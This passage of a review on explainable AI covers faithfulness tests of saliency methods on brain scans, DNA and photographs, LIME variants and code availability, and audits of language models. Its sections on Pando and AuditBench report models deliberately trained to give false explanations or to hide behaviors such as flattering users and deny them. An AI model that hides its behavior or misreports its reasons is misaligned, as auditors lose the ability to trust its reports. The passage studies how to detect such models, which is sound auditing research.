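They checked the result by blanking out the target structure and training new networks. Blanking out the hippocampus reduced the share of variation a network could predict from 72% to 4%, so an explanation that misses the hippocampus is wrong about the original network. The table shows how often the target was among the three most highlighted regions.

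| Measurement | Grad-CAM, third layer group | Grad-CAM, last layer | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, intensity | 90% | 71% | 99% |
| Putamen, intensity | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Caudate, volume | 8% | 84% | 100% |
| Hippocampus, volume | 65% | 6% | 99% |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Orbital gyrus, area | 4% | 68% | 99% |
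| Gyrus rectus, area | 18% | 61% | 99% |

Neither layer is always the better choice. A hospital that chose the third group because it worked for the hippocampus would usually miss the caudate, no matter how many times it repeated the run. SmoothGrad, the only random explainer in the study, found the target almost every time with just 20 noisy copies.

LRP often highlighted regions more than 2 centimeters from the target. For the hippocampus, this happened in 41 to 72% of cases, depending on the LRP rules used, and almost never with SmoothGrad. Some of these regions may be relevant, because a network may need to compare a hippocampus with the rest of the brain to predict what is unusual about it, and a faithful map could show the regions used for comparison. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that medical users mainly need to see the structure that the prediction is about. Such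 comparisons wouldn't justify Grad-CAM's maps, which often missed the target itself.

The choice of rule matters as much for LRP as the choice of layer does for Grad-CAM. Input × Gradient, which multiplies each voxel by its gradient, is equivalent to LRP with its most basic rule, and it performed well on the scans. The rules that performed badly are standard for photographs, where they outline objects cleanly. In brain scans they may highlight sharp boundaries, such as the edges of the ventricles, whether or not the network uses them.

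Input × Gradient, however, implicitly compares each voxel with a baseline of zero, which in a brain scan means tissue outside the brain or an imaging error. Siegel and colleagues recommend SmoothGrad partly because it needs no baseline, although the user still has to choose how much noise to add.

When the researchers ran the same explainers on photographs from ImageNet, the ranking reversed: LRP and Grad-CAM did well and SmoothGrad did worse. The photographs are a weaker test because the ground truth, as in the reproduction of SLICE, was only the object's outline. Still, good results on photographs were a poor guide to results on brain scans. Klein and colleagues found independent support for this. Grad-CAM's median rank for faithfulness was 14th of 17 on three-dimensional medical images, and they advise against using it on such data.

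### General and network-specific explainers in the same test

Siegel and colleagues tested only network-specific explainers. Klein and colleagues tested both network-specific and model-agnostic explainers, using 11 measures of faithfulness that often gave conflicting results. Their data were photographs and other flat images, three-dimensional medical images, and point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. For each kind of data, they used three datasets and three network architectures. The table gives the median rank over the 11 measures, where 1 is best.

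| Explainer | Type | Images (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | General | 16 | 6 |
| Kernel SHAP | General | 15 | 7 |
| Occlusion | General | 10 | 10 |
| Expected Gradients | Network-specific | 4 | 9 |
| Integrated Gradients | Network-specific | 8 | 7 |
| Plain gradient | Network-specific | 11 | 9 |
| LRP | Network-specific | 14 | 10 |

LIME and Kernel SHAP, the two model-agnostic explainers that fit a linear model to random samples, ranked near the bottom on images. This is the best evidence here for preferring gradients on large inputs, but Occlusion, which is also model-agnostic, ranked ahead of plain gradients and LRP. On point clouds, which have far fewer values, LIME had the best mean rank. Klein and colleagues attribute some of the difference to the difficulty of finding good patches, which LIME and Kernel SHAP need on images. They recommend Expected Gradients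 as a first choice in many situations, although point clouds are a clear exception.

They also found that adding SmoothGrad to other explainers did not substantially improve faithfulness. This seems to conflict with the results on brain scans, where SmoothGrad did much better than Grad-CAM and LRP. But other simple gradient methods also did well on the scans, so the noise SmoothGrad adds may have contributed less than the gradients themselves.

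General explainers can alter DNA more naturally than most inputs, because replacing one letter with another produces a sequence that could exist. In silico mutagenesis makes every such replacement at each position and records the change in output. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 single-letter changes, so the method is slow, but it needs no random sampling. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, compared in silico mutagenesis with LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a baseline back through a network) and the Categorical Jacobian, which measures how changes at one position affect predictions at the others. They used three DNA models, trained to predict whether each of five proteins binds to a sequence.

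The explanations differed widely. The highest average rank correlation was 0.37, between mutagenesis and LIME, and the average was slightly negative between Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian. Agreement was better on the 20 most important positions, where Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT had the highest average Jaccard index, 0.49, or about 13 shared positions. Both best-matched pairs consist of explainers of the same type, so some of their agreement may come from shared errors.

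To measure faithfulness, the researchers masked positions in order of importance and recorded how fast the predicted probability fell. They also restored masked positions in the same order. For the protein CTCF, on the model with the best predictions, the probability fell fastest when positions were ranked by mutagenesis, followed by LIME and Integrated Gradients. DeepLIFT's ranking gave one of the slowest falls. Across the five proteins, Integrated Gradients usually scored best, but its scores varied a lot. The researchers conclude that "no method consistently excels".

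For two of the proteins, SP1 and TBP, masking the top positions hardly lowered the prediction, whichever explainer had ranked them. The highlighted positions also rarely overlapped with the known binding sites. Yet the model classified SP1 sequences with 87% accuracy. It may have relied on the overall mix of letters, which is distinctive where these proteins bind. If so, no short list of positions could explain the prediction well, and an explanation that pointed to the binding site would be biologically plausible but unfaithful to the model.

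### When the explainer resembles the test

Gu and colleagues used a similar test on photographs. They divided each image into 64 patches and, starting from a baseline image, revealed them in order of importance. The insertion score is the network's average output as the patches are revealed, so it is high if the first few patches are enough for the network to recognize the object. The deletion score comes from removing patches in the same order, and lower is better. The results below are for photographs that each network classified correctly.

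| Explainer | Access | CLIP RN101: insertion | CLIP RN101: deletion | ResNet-101: insertion | ResNet-101: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| RISE | Outputs only | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Greedy search | Outputs only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.84 | 0.13 |

Greedy search tries each patch, keeps the one that most improves a score based on the network's output, and repeats with the remaining patches. It takes about 4,000 forward passes, roughly as many as RISE in the earlier table. On CLIP RN101, the gradient method IG2 scored about the same as plain gradients. The paper cites the original work on Integrated Gradients for IG2.

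Both general explainers scored clearly higher than the gradient maps, but the test favors them. Greedy search optimizes nearly the same quantity that the test measures, so its high score mainly shows that better orderings exist than those from the gradient maps. RISE has a smaller advantage because it also uses the network's responses to partly hidden images. A gradient describes the effect of small changes to the complete photograph, so a gradient map could be right about those effects and still predict poorly what happens when most of the image is missing. Among thousands of masked images, greedy search may also find one that the network labels correctly for a strange reason, such as the shape of the mask, and insertion scores would not detect this.

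Greedy search can miss two patches that matter only in combination, like x₂ and x₃ in the earlier example, because adding either one alone may bring no benefit. Gu and colleagues propose TRACE, which draws random sets of eight patches, keeps the best sets, and makes their patches more likely to be drawn in the next round. Starting greedy search from the best set raised the insertion score from 0.84 to 0.87 on 100 photographs and used fewer queries. Starting from a purely random set lowered the score to about 0.83, so the improvement came from learning which patches to sample.

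### Whether the label predicts faithfulness

In these tests, whether a method is model-agnostic or network-specific does not reliably predict its faithfulness. Methods of the same type often differ as much as methods of different types, and their ranking changes with the data and the test. This is less surprising given the earlier proof that a variant of LIME matches SmoothGrad on average. A hospital can use the distinction to judge whether an explainer will run on its network and roughly how much computation it will need. To check whether the maps are right, it could follow Siegel and colleagues and train a similar network on a task whose answer lies in a known region.

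Such checks are still rare. In their genomic study, Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers and found that 86% used a single explainer. They recommend using at least three explainers from different families and treating strong disagreement as a warning. The choice of families matters because Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT may agree for reasons that have little to do with the network.

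## What access to a language model's internals adds

People can ask a language model for its reasons, but not an image network or a boosted tree. A white-box tool for language models therefore has two easier alternatives: observing the model's answers and asking the model to explain them. However, a model can give fluent reasons that have little to do with how it reached its answer. *Pando*, by Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), tests whether looking inside a model helps to predict its decisions when its own explanations are true, missing or false.

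### The design of Pando

A white-box tool that finds a model's rule adds nothing if an auditor could have learned the rule by asking the model. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. To control for it, they built models whose rules they knew and whose honesty they had set.

Each model makes yes-or-no decisions about inputs with ten named fields, five numeric and five with two possible values. It decides whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a policy. For each model, the researchers drew a random decision tree that uses one to four of the fields. They fine-tuned (trained further) a copy of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google with public weights, on 100,000 examples of the tree's decisions. They kept the copy only if it matched the tree on more than 95% of new cases. The tree never appears in the prompt, so it can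 only be in the weights.

The copies differ in what they learned to say after the decision:

- **No explanation:** the training examples contain only decisions.
- **Truthful explanation:** each decision comes with a reason taken from the real tree, such as "yes, because logging = Off".
- **False explanation:** each correct decision comes with a reason taken from another tree, which shares no fields with the real one.

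With 20 models for each combination of three topics, four tree depths and three kinds of training, there are 720 models in all.

In the test, an AI reader, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, receives ten randomly chosen inputs with the decisions of the model under study and writes a rule to describe how that model decides. GPT-4.1 then applies the rule to 90 other inputs, and accuracy is the share on which the result matches the model's decision. In some versions, GPT-5.1 also receives the output of one tool, computed on the same ten inputs. In another, it receives the model's own explanation, which the researchers obtained by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because" and letting it continue for ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

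The main white-box tools were these:

- **Plain gradient** measures how strongly the difference between the scores for "yes" and "no" responds to small changes in each field.
- **RelP** (relevance patching) does the same with a modified backward pass that follows rules from layer-wise relevance propagation.
- **Logit lens** applies the model's final output step to its earlier layers, to show which words each layer already favors.
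- **A sparse autoencoder** is a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a few active features out of thousands, each with an automatically written description.
- **Circuit tracing** draws a graph of such features from the words of the input to the answer, with a weight on each link.

### Accuracy with and without each tool

The table gives the average accuracy in percent over 240 models per column, with 90% confidence intervals.

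| Information besides the ten decisions | No explanation | Truthful | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 ± 2.3 | 73.0 ± 2.3 | 75.0 ± 2.3 |
| Model's own explanation | 76.4 ± 2.3 | 81.8 ± 2.0 | 73.1 ± 2.3 |
| RelP | 79.7 ± 2.1 | 79.4 ± 2.0 | 78.7 ± 2.1 |
| Plain gradient | 77.9 ± 2.2 | 75.8 ± 2.2 | 77.6 ± 2.2 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 ± 2.3 | 72.8 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.2 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 ± 2.3 | 72.0 ± 2.3 | 74.9 ± 2.2 |
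| Circuit tracing | 73.3 ± 2.4 | 70.7 ± 2.3 | 75.5 ± 2.3 |

When the model explained itself truthfully, its explanation added 8.8 points. No white-box tool did better, though RelP came close enough for the intervals to overlap. When the explanation was missing or false, the two gradient methods added roughly 3 to 5 points. The other three tools scored between 2.3 points below the plain reader and 0.5 above it, so they gave no reliable help. Every method was tested on the same models and the same ten decisions, so the differences between rows are probably more certain than the overlapping intervals suggest.

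The size of the gain depends on the rule. For trees with two fields, RelP raised accuracy from 83.9% to 90.4%. For trees with four fields, every method scored between 57% and 61%, not far above guessing. Finding the right fields is easier than finding the thresholds at which a decision changes, and the gradients helped more with finding the fields. The researchers scored the fields named in each rule by F1, which combines the share of named fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that are named. Without explanations, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4.

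One black-box method did about as well as the plain gradient without using the model's internals or an AI reader. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten decisions, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1%, 76.3% and 78.5% in the three columns. The method relies on knowing beforehand that the rule is a small decision tree, and an auditor of a real model seldom knows that much. Still, the result suggests that a good assumption about the model can help as much as access to its gradients.

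### Why the gradients helped

According to the researchers, gradients show how the model uses a field, while the other tools mostly show what the input is about. Their example is a model that answers "yes" for every used car. For a used white BMW, RelP gave the highest score to the car's condition (7.85), followed by price (6.82) and year (4.80). The sparse autoencoder's top features had descriptions such as "code structure and related programming concepts". Even after the researchers filtered for car-related words, many of the features were about BMWs or car models in general. Such features are active because the text mentions a BMW, whether or not the brand affects the decision. The logit lens showed that the model favored "yes" by the middle layers, but not why.

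A test of this explanation on 80 car models measured how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on the field's name and how much on whether the model's rule used the field. For RelP, the name accounted for 3% of the variation and the field's role in the rule for another 56%. For the logit lens, the figures were 47% and 2%.

They also compared each field's score in models that use the field with its score in models that do not. The RelP score was higher in the model that uses the field about 90% of the time, the plain gradient score about 85% of the time, and the sparse autoencoder score about 50% of the time, which is chance. This comparison does not involve the AI reader, so a weak reader cannot explain the sparse autoencoders' poor results.

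### A bound on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on the benefit of any white-box tool. Let D be the observed decisions, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new input and Y the model's decision on it. If A is the accuracy of the best possible predictor given certain information, then

0 ≤ A(D, V, W) − A(D, V) ≤ √( ½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X) ).

The quantity I is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already knows D, V and X. If a truthful explanation reveals the whole rule, no uncertainty about the decision remains, so I is zero and no tool can improve the prediction.

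The bound is much less restrictive when I is above zero. A gain of 5 percentage points requires an I of at least 2 × 0.05², or 0.005, which is less than 1% of the uncertainty of a coin toss (0.693 on the same scale). The bound therefore allows a tool that removes that little uncertainty to deliver the whole gain seen in *Pando*. The lower limit of zero applies only to the best possible predictor, which can ignore useless information. A real reader can be distracted by it, and GPT-5.1 did slightly worse with circuit traces than without them in two of the three columns.

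### Limits of the test

*Pando* uses one small model and shallow rules over clearly labeled fields, whereas real models may rely on unnamed features spread over a long text. The researchers argue that a tool that fails under these easier conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones. This argument is persuasive for tools meant to find which part of an input decided the outcome, but less so for sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. For both of those, the researchers used existing collections trained on the original Gemma, and these may have no features for a rule that fine-tuning added later. Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data to keep the model closer to the original did not help.

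The test also limits the black-box side, because the reader gets only ten queries and cannot choose them. An outsider who suspected that a car's condition mattered could submit the same car as new and as used and compare the answers. Changing each of the ten fields once would take only ten more queries. RelP led by about 10 points when there were only three decisions to look at, and the methods moved closer together when there were more. Gradients are therefore most valuable when queries are scarce, which is rarely the case for a bank's engineers, who can run their own model a million times.

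The researchers had an AI agent, Claude Code, look for a better way to present the tools' output, since this might have changed the ranking. It tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best raised accuracy on the car models from RelP's 80.7% to 82.7%, which is within the margin of error. More than 45 discarded attempts, including some with sparse autoencoders or attention weights, found no new source of information.

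### Hidden behaviors and natural ones

Two larger studies reached similar conclusions about reading activations, though neither tested gradient attribution. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to deny them. An AI investigator that could only chat with a model identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs. The three tools that helped it most were all black-box. Adding a helper model that wrote many varied openings for the target to complete as plain text raised the success rate to 58.0%. Logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model.

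White-box tools did help on some of the models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the researchers had implanted the behavior with documents describing it and had used the milder of two methods to train the model not to confess. The rate hardly changed on models trained on example conversations. Zhong and colleagues' main objection to *AuditBench* is that it sets no tight limit on questions, so a good questioner can often get the answer from the model directly, leaving little for a white-box tool to find.

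Implanted behaviors may also be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied mistakes and oddities that arise on their own. For example, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers changed the parameter names "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers showed an AI predictor a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, and asked it to judge whether the edit would change the behavior. Three tools that read activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its judgments. One of the tools describes activations in plain English, but its descriptions included a causal link between the edited text and the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that changed a behavior. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that finding this link may require access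 to weights or circuits, or that current tools may miss it even though it is present in the activations.

*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) reports more encouraging results. Its method strengthens or weakens a concept in a model's activations and measures the effect on the model's decisions. This often revealed substantial bias where a standard test with altered inputs found little. The researchers confirmed the bias by altering the inputs in a different way, so a black-box test could have found it too. Access to the internals was still useful because it showed that the standard test had missed this bias.

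### Open weights and ready-made tools

Of the methods *Pando* compares, an outsider who can only query a model can use only those in the first two rows of the table, and the second only if the provider lets users write the start of the model's answer. The outsider can't get RelP's gain when the model's own explanations are untrustworthy, which is when that gain matters most.

Open weights are enough to compute a model's gradients, but some tools also need trained components such as sparse autoencoders. Zhong and colleagues chose Gemma-2-2B partly because it is quick to work with and partly because public tools for it already existed: Gemma Scope, a collection of trained sparse autoencoders, and a program for circuit tracing. Without Gemma Scope, they would have had to train an autoencoder for every layer. Sheshadri and colleagues also used existing sparse autoencoders, from the company Goodfire,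 for their Llama model. Public tools make a model convenient to test, so tests accumulate on the few models that have them. A bank that runs another open model can compute its gradients immediately, but it would have to train its own autoencoders and would learn little from *Pando* about how well they work.

### Randomness from training the explainer

Once someone has trained a sparse autoencoder, it is deterministic. The random step comes earlier. A sparse autoencoder computes

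z = σ(W·h + b) and ĥ = W′·z + b′,

where h is the list of activations, z holds the strengths of the features, σ sets most of them to zero, and ĥ is an attempt to rebuild h from the few that remain. Training adjusts W, W′, b and b′ until ĥ is close to h. It starts from random weights, and the seed determines which.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders from different random seeds on the same layer of a small language model, Pythia 160M. Each had 32,768 features and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features of the two autoencoders to maximize average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its row in W and its column in W′ each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's, where 1 means the same direction. The two autoencoders shared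 42% of their features. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

Even with nine autoencoders, about 35% of one autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another autoencoder responded to fragments of longer words. Two auditors using different random seeds could therefore list different things that the same model represents, without either making a mistake. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the concepts a model uses.

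An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its training was robust to two different seeds. Paulo and Belrose attributed the difference from their own result to that paper's smaller autoencoders and different σ. They found more agreement between seeds when autoencoders were smaller, when training was longer, and when they used the older ReLU design instead of the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features.

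Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, accept the finding but consider it less serious. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and found that features reappeared about 75% of the time on average. This figure is not directly comparable with the 42% above, because the model, the size and the matching rule all differ. Most features reappeared in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none, with few in between. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

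As a group, the unstable features covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that region differently, just as many different pairs of directions can span the same plane. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations, so good reconstruction does not identify a unique set.

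This is somewhat reassuring for an auditor who looks only at features with large effects. It is less reassuring for one searching for rare behavior, because the unstable features were also rarer, active on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest pooling the features from several runs and keeping those that recur. Autoencoders built this way reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones.

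Repeating LIME with a new seed takes seconds or minutes, but training a new autoencoder may take billions of tokens, so most users download one and never see how the results vary with the seed. Comparing autoencoders within Gemma Scope doesn't show this variation either, because its makers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every autoencoder in the collection from the same seed. *Pando*'s results for sparse autoencoders therefore also come from a single seed.

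### Randomness in the model being explained

Even an explainer with no random step can give different results if the model's answers vary. A language model assigns a score yᵢ to every possible next token and picks token i with probability

pᵢ = exp(yᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(yⱼ/T),

where T is the temperature. For two tokens with scores of 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at T = 1 and 99.3% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the program simply takes the token with the highest score. As *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) puts it, the same prompt should then in theory always give the same output.

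Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues report sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and further differences followed.

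Other users' requests can change a language model's output. A server processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and the order can change the result because computers round. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. The errors are normally tiny, but they can change which token comes next when two tokens have nearly equal scores.

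Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affects their order, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a separate speed test, the time for 1,000 short answers rose from 26 to 42 seconds. Users can trade speed for identical answers in this way only if they run an open model themselves. *GYROval* (2026) reports that hosted models are not guaranteed to be deterministic, and that Anthropic warns in its documentation that answers can vary at temperature zero.

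*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) examines how Shapley values are affected when a model gives different outputs for the same prompt. Suppose a prompt contains two statements, and the model's output scores 0.2 with neither, 0.4 with only the second and 0.9 with both. The calculation needs the score for the first statement alone twice, once for each statement's Shapley value. If the model's output scores 0.6 when calculating the first statement's value and 0.5 when calculating the second's, the values are 0.45 and 0.30. They add up to 0.75, but the difference between the scores with both statements and with neither is 0.70. Shapley values are normally guaranteed to add up to that difference, and here the guarantee fails even though no feature sets are sampled.

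Storing each answer and reusing it restores the guarantee. It also reduces the number of queries needed for ten features from 10,240 to 1,024. But the explanation then depends on which answer came first. If the program stores 0.6, the values are 0.45 and 0.25, and if it stores 0.5, they are 0.40 and 0.30. Naudot and colleagues warn that users may then think the model is more predictable than it is. Averaging several answers for each set of features before storing the result would keep the sum correct and reduce the noise, but it would require more queries.

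Setting the temperature to zero changes the behavior being explained. A model that answers "yes" 60% of the time at its normal temperature answers "yes" nearly every time at zero, so an explanation produced at zero may not fit the model as customers use it. *GYROval* cites a true-or-false example in which lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the expected score from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance of the estimate.

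The effect of the remaining variation depends on which output the explainer uses. Rounding errors will rarely change a single yes-or-no answer, but an explainer that compares whole paragraphs, as *llmSHAP* does, can pick up every change of wording. An AI reader adds further variation. During the automated search in *Pando*, the same code scored 83.5% and then 77.3% in consecutive runs of a quick test with four models, because GPT's answers had changed. That gap is larger than RelP's average lead over the plain reader, and the agent switched to a test with 40 models before relying on any further comparison.

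## Which LIME variants get compared, and which have public code

Public tools influence which explainers and models researchers test. Dozens of LIME variants exist, but someone proposing a new one can run only those that have public code or are described clearly enough to reimplement. Knab and colleagues, who surveyed these variants, concluded that missing code distorts the comparisons.

### How the survey recorded code

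Knab and colleagues searched for papers from 2016 to 2025 that build on the original LIME paper, and narrowed down more than 20,000 candidates using phrases such as "LIME issues" and "LIME improvements". They judged each paper by its quality, methods and venue, and followed up its references. They kept only papers that address a limitation of LIME within LIME's own framework, including preprints that offered something new. For each technique, they recorded the problem it addresses, the type of data, the changes to LIME, the evaluation and whether code was available.

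About half of the techniques had no public code, and the survey gives only this total. Knab and colleagues' website has a column for code and a form for suggesting new papers, so the share there may change as the list grows. The linked code may also be incomplete.

According to the survey, many papers start from a known weakness of LIME but compare their new variant only with standard LIME. Papers that do include another variant often choose S-LIME, which decides during the run how many copies to draw, or BayLIME, which adds prior knowledge. Knab and colleagues attribute this choice to both methods having public code. They deliberately don't name the papers they criticize, and they don't count the comparisons, so the claim rests on their reading of the literature.

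### What a comparison with LIME alone hides

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, made a broader comparison than most. The surrogate in their variant, NDT-LIME, is a decision tree with gradual instead of sharp splits. They explained a neural network on eight tabular datasets and measured fidelity by R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. NDT-LIME averaged 0.75. The table shows its lead over LIME and three of the ten variants compared, with averages calculated from the published scores.

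| Baseline | Average R² | NDT-LIME's lead |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| BayLIME | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| S-LIME | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| GLIME | 0.66 | 0.09 |

If LIME had been the only baseline, NDT-LIME's improvement would have looked almost three times as large as it does against GLIME. GLIME beat NDT-LIME on two of the eight datasets, breast tumors and house prices in Ames, Iowa.

Many papers still compare a new LIME variant with only one or two other methods. The benchmark in *SymTorch* (2026) compares a new variant, SLIME, only with LIME, at five points in each of eight datasets. The fidelity tests in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) compare the new HF-LIME only with LIME and LEMON. Such comparisons are easy to miscount because SLIME, S-LIME and s-LIME are three different methods, as are GLIME, G-LIME and gLIME.

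### How code can turn a method into a standard baseline

The survey's explanation can be extended into a chain of four steps:

1. A team releases code, so that others can run the method in hours instead of spending weeks programming it.
2. The inventors of the next variant use it as a baseline. They can seldom copy its published scores, because the original papers used different data. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list liver and hepatitis patients for DLIME, for example, and recordings of people walking for GMM-LIME.
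3. Each comparison brings a citation and makes the method better known. Reviewers begin to expect it, and developers add it to software libraries.
4. Benchmarks take their explainers from those libraries, which leads to more tests.

The benchmark *BEExAI* (2024) takes all six of its listed explainers, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, from Captum, an open-source library for neural networks. *Software Frameworks for Explainable AI in Time Series Classification* (Peter, Gumpfer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Quantus, a popular program for evaluating explanations, offers 26 explainers, all from Captum and two other libraries. Someone has to write extra code before such a test can include a method from outside these libraries.

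LIME itself spread this way. CRAN's *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* describes the R version as a port of the Python package. The reasons for the earlier steps are harder to document, because papers rarely explain the choice of baseline.

Public code can also turn out to be unusable in a comparison. *How Reliable and Stable are Explanations of XAI Methods?* (2024) set out to compare feature rankings across explainers, but some were unsuitable because their libraries were outdated or needed incompatible versions of other software. One explainer, CIU, had worked in the team's earlier studies, but after an update it apparently no longer produced the rankings they needed.

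### Widely used, seldom evaluated

A method can be widely used without having passed many tests. Mainali and Weber (2023), in *What's meant by explainable model*, reviewed 187 papers that applied a machine-learning model to a practical problem, called the model explainable and used an explainer on it. They counted an explainer as evaluated if the paper contained any experiment on the quality of its explanations, even a case study. Even by this generous standard, 152 papers (81%) did not evaluate their explainer.

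| What the paper used | Evaluated | Not evaluated | Share evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | 10 | 92 | 10% |
| LIME library | 3 | 14 | 18% |
| Several explainers, such as SHAP and LIME | 6 | 13 | 32% |
| A new explainer | 16 | 33 | 33% |

Papers that relied on the SHAP library alone were the least likely to check its explanations. One reason may be that people who propose a new explainer have to show that it works, while those who use a well-known library can cite the original paper. But the original tests used other models and data, so a bank that uses SHAP still doesn't know whether the explanations are right for its own lending model.

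Mainali and Weber's review can't show how popular SHAP and LIME are compared with other explainers, because they searched for papers that mention one of the two. They also included only open-access papers, and their search ended in December 2022. The genomics survey by Zhou, Huang and Li is more recent, but it instead counts how many explainers each paper used.

### Does public code cause the comparisons?

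Knab and colleagues report that the LIME variants with public code are the ones other researchers compare against. This is an association, and other advantages of S-LIME (2021) and BayLIME (2020) could also explain why they get compared. Researchers have had years to find them. Both appeared at well-known conferences and address LIME's instability. They also work on text, tables and images, so most researchers can run them on their own data.

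Public code alone does not make a LIME variant a frequent choice for comparison. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list public repositories for DLIME, MeLIME and OptiLIME, which are about as old as BayLIME or older. MeLIME and OptiLIME also handle all three kinds of data. Yet the survey names only S-LIME and BayLIME as frequent choices.

Variants without public code can also be compared. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos list 13 earlier variants, eight with a repository and five without. Their comparison includes six of the eight and four of the five, so having a repository made no visible difference. The two methods with code that they left out, Anchors and LORE, produce rules instead of a score for every feature, which probably made them unsuitable for the tests. But this is one unusually thorough paper, and teams with less time may well compare only the methods they can download.

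Separating the explanations would require recording when each method's code appeared and counting the comparisons by outside teams before and after that date. Similar methods without code would serve as a control group. Suppose outside teams compared their work with a method once a year before its code appeared and four times a year afterwards, while comparisons with the control methods rose from one a year to two. Code would then be a plausible reason for about two of the three additional comparisons. An experiment would give a firmer answer. A funder could pay programmers to implement a random half of the variants that lack code, then check whether those variants appear more often in later papers than the other half.

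### SurvLIME, a method whose code came later

SurvLIME would be a candidate for the before-and-after count. It explains survival models, which predict the time until an event such as a patient's death or a borrower's first missed payment. *SurvLIME* (2020) replaces LIME's linear surrogate with a Cox model, a standard formula in which each feature raises or lowers the risk by a constant factor.

The team that developed SurvLIME made the first comparison within about two months, so it needed no public code. In *SurvLIME-Inf*, Utkin, Kovalev and Kasimov (2020) changed how SurvLIME measures the distance between two predictions, and reported better results when the training set is very small. Other people later released two public packages. One is an R package that also contains a rival explainer, SurvSHAP(t), and the other is the first known Python version, which Pachón-García, Hernández-Pérez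 and colleagues (2023) presented in *SurvLIMEpy*.

This order of events suggests that causation can also run the other way. SurvLIME was the first explainer of its kind, which gave outsiders a reason to write code for it. If comparisons with SurvLIME increased after 2022, the packages might be the cause, or growing interest in survival models might have led to both.

### What gets lost when others rewrite a method

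SurvLIME also supports the main counterargument to the survey, that a clearly described algorithm does not need its inventors' code. Pachón-García and colleagues programmed it from the published description, though they had to make some decisions themselves. The SurvLIME paper gives no value for a small constant that sets the length of the last time interval, so they chose 0.000001. More importantly, they found that neither it nor the original LIME paper specifies how to generate the altered copies, a choice that can change the explanation. They draw the copies from a bell curve centered on the person in question, with a spread that depends on the number of records and features.

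SurvLIME needs an estimate of how risk builds up over time for a baseline person, but it is unclear which estimator Pachón-García and colleagues' package uses. They describe using the Nelson–Aalen estimator, which ignores people's features. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024), both their package and the R package use the Breslow estimator, which takes the features into account. A user would have to read the code to find out which description is right.

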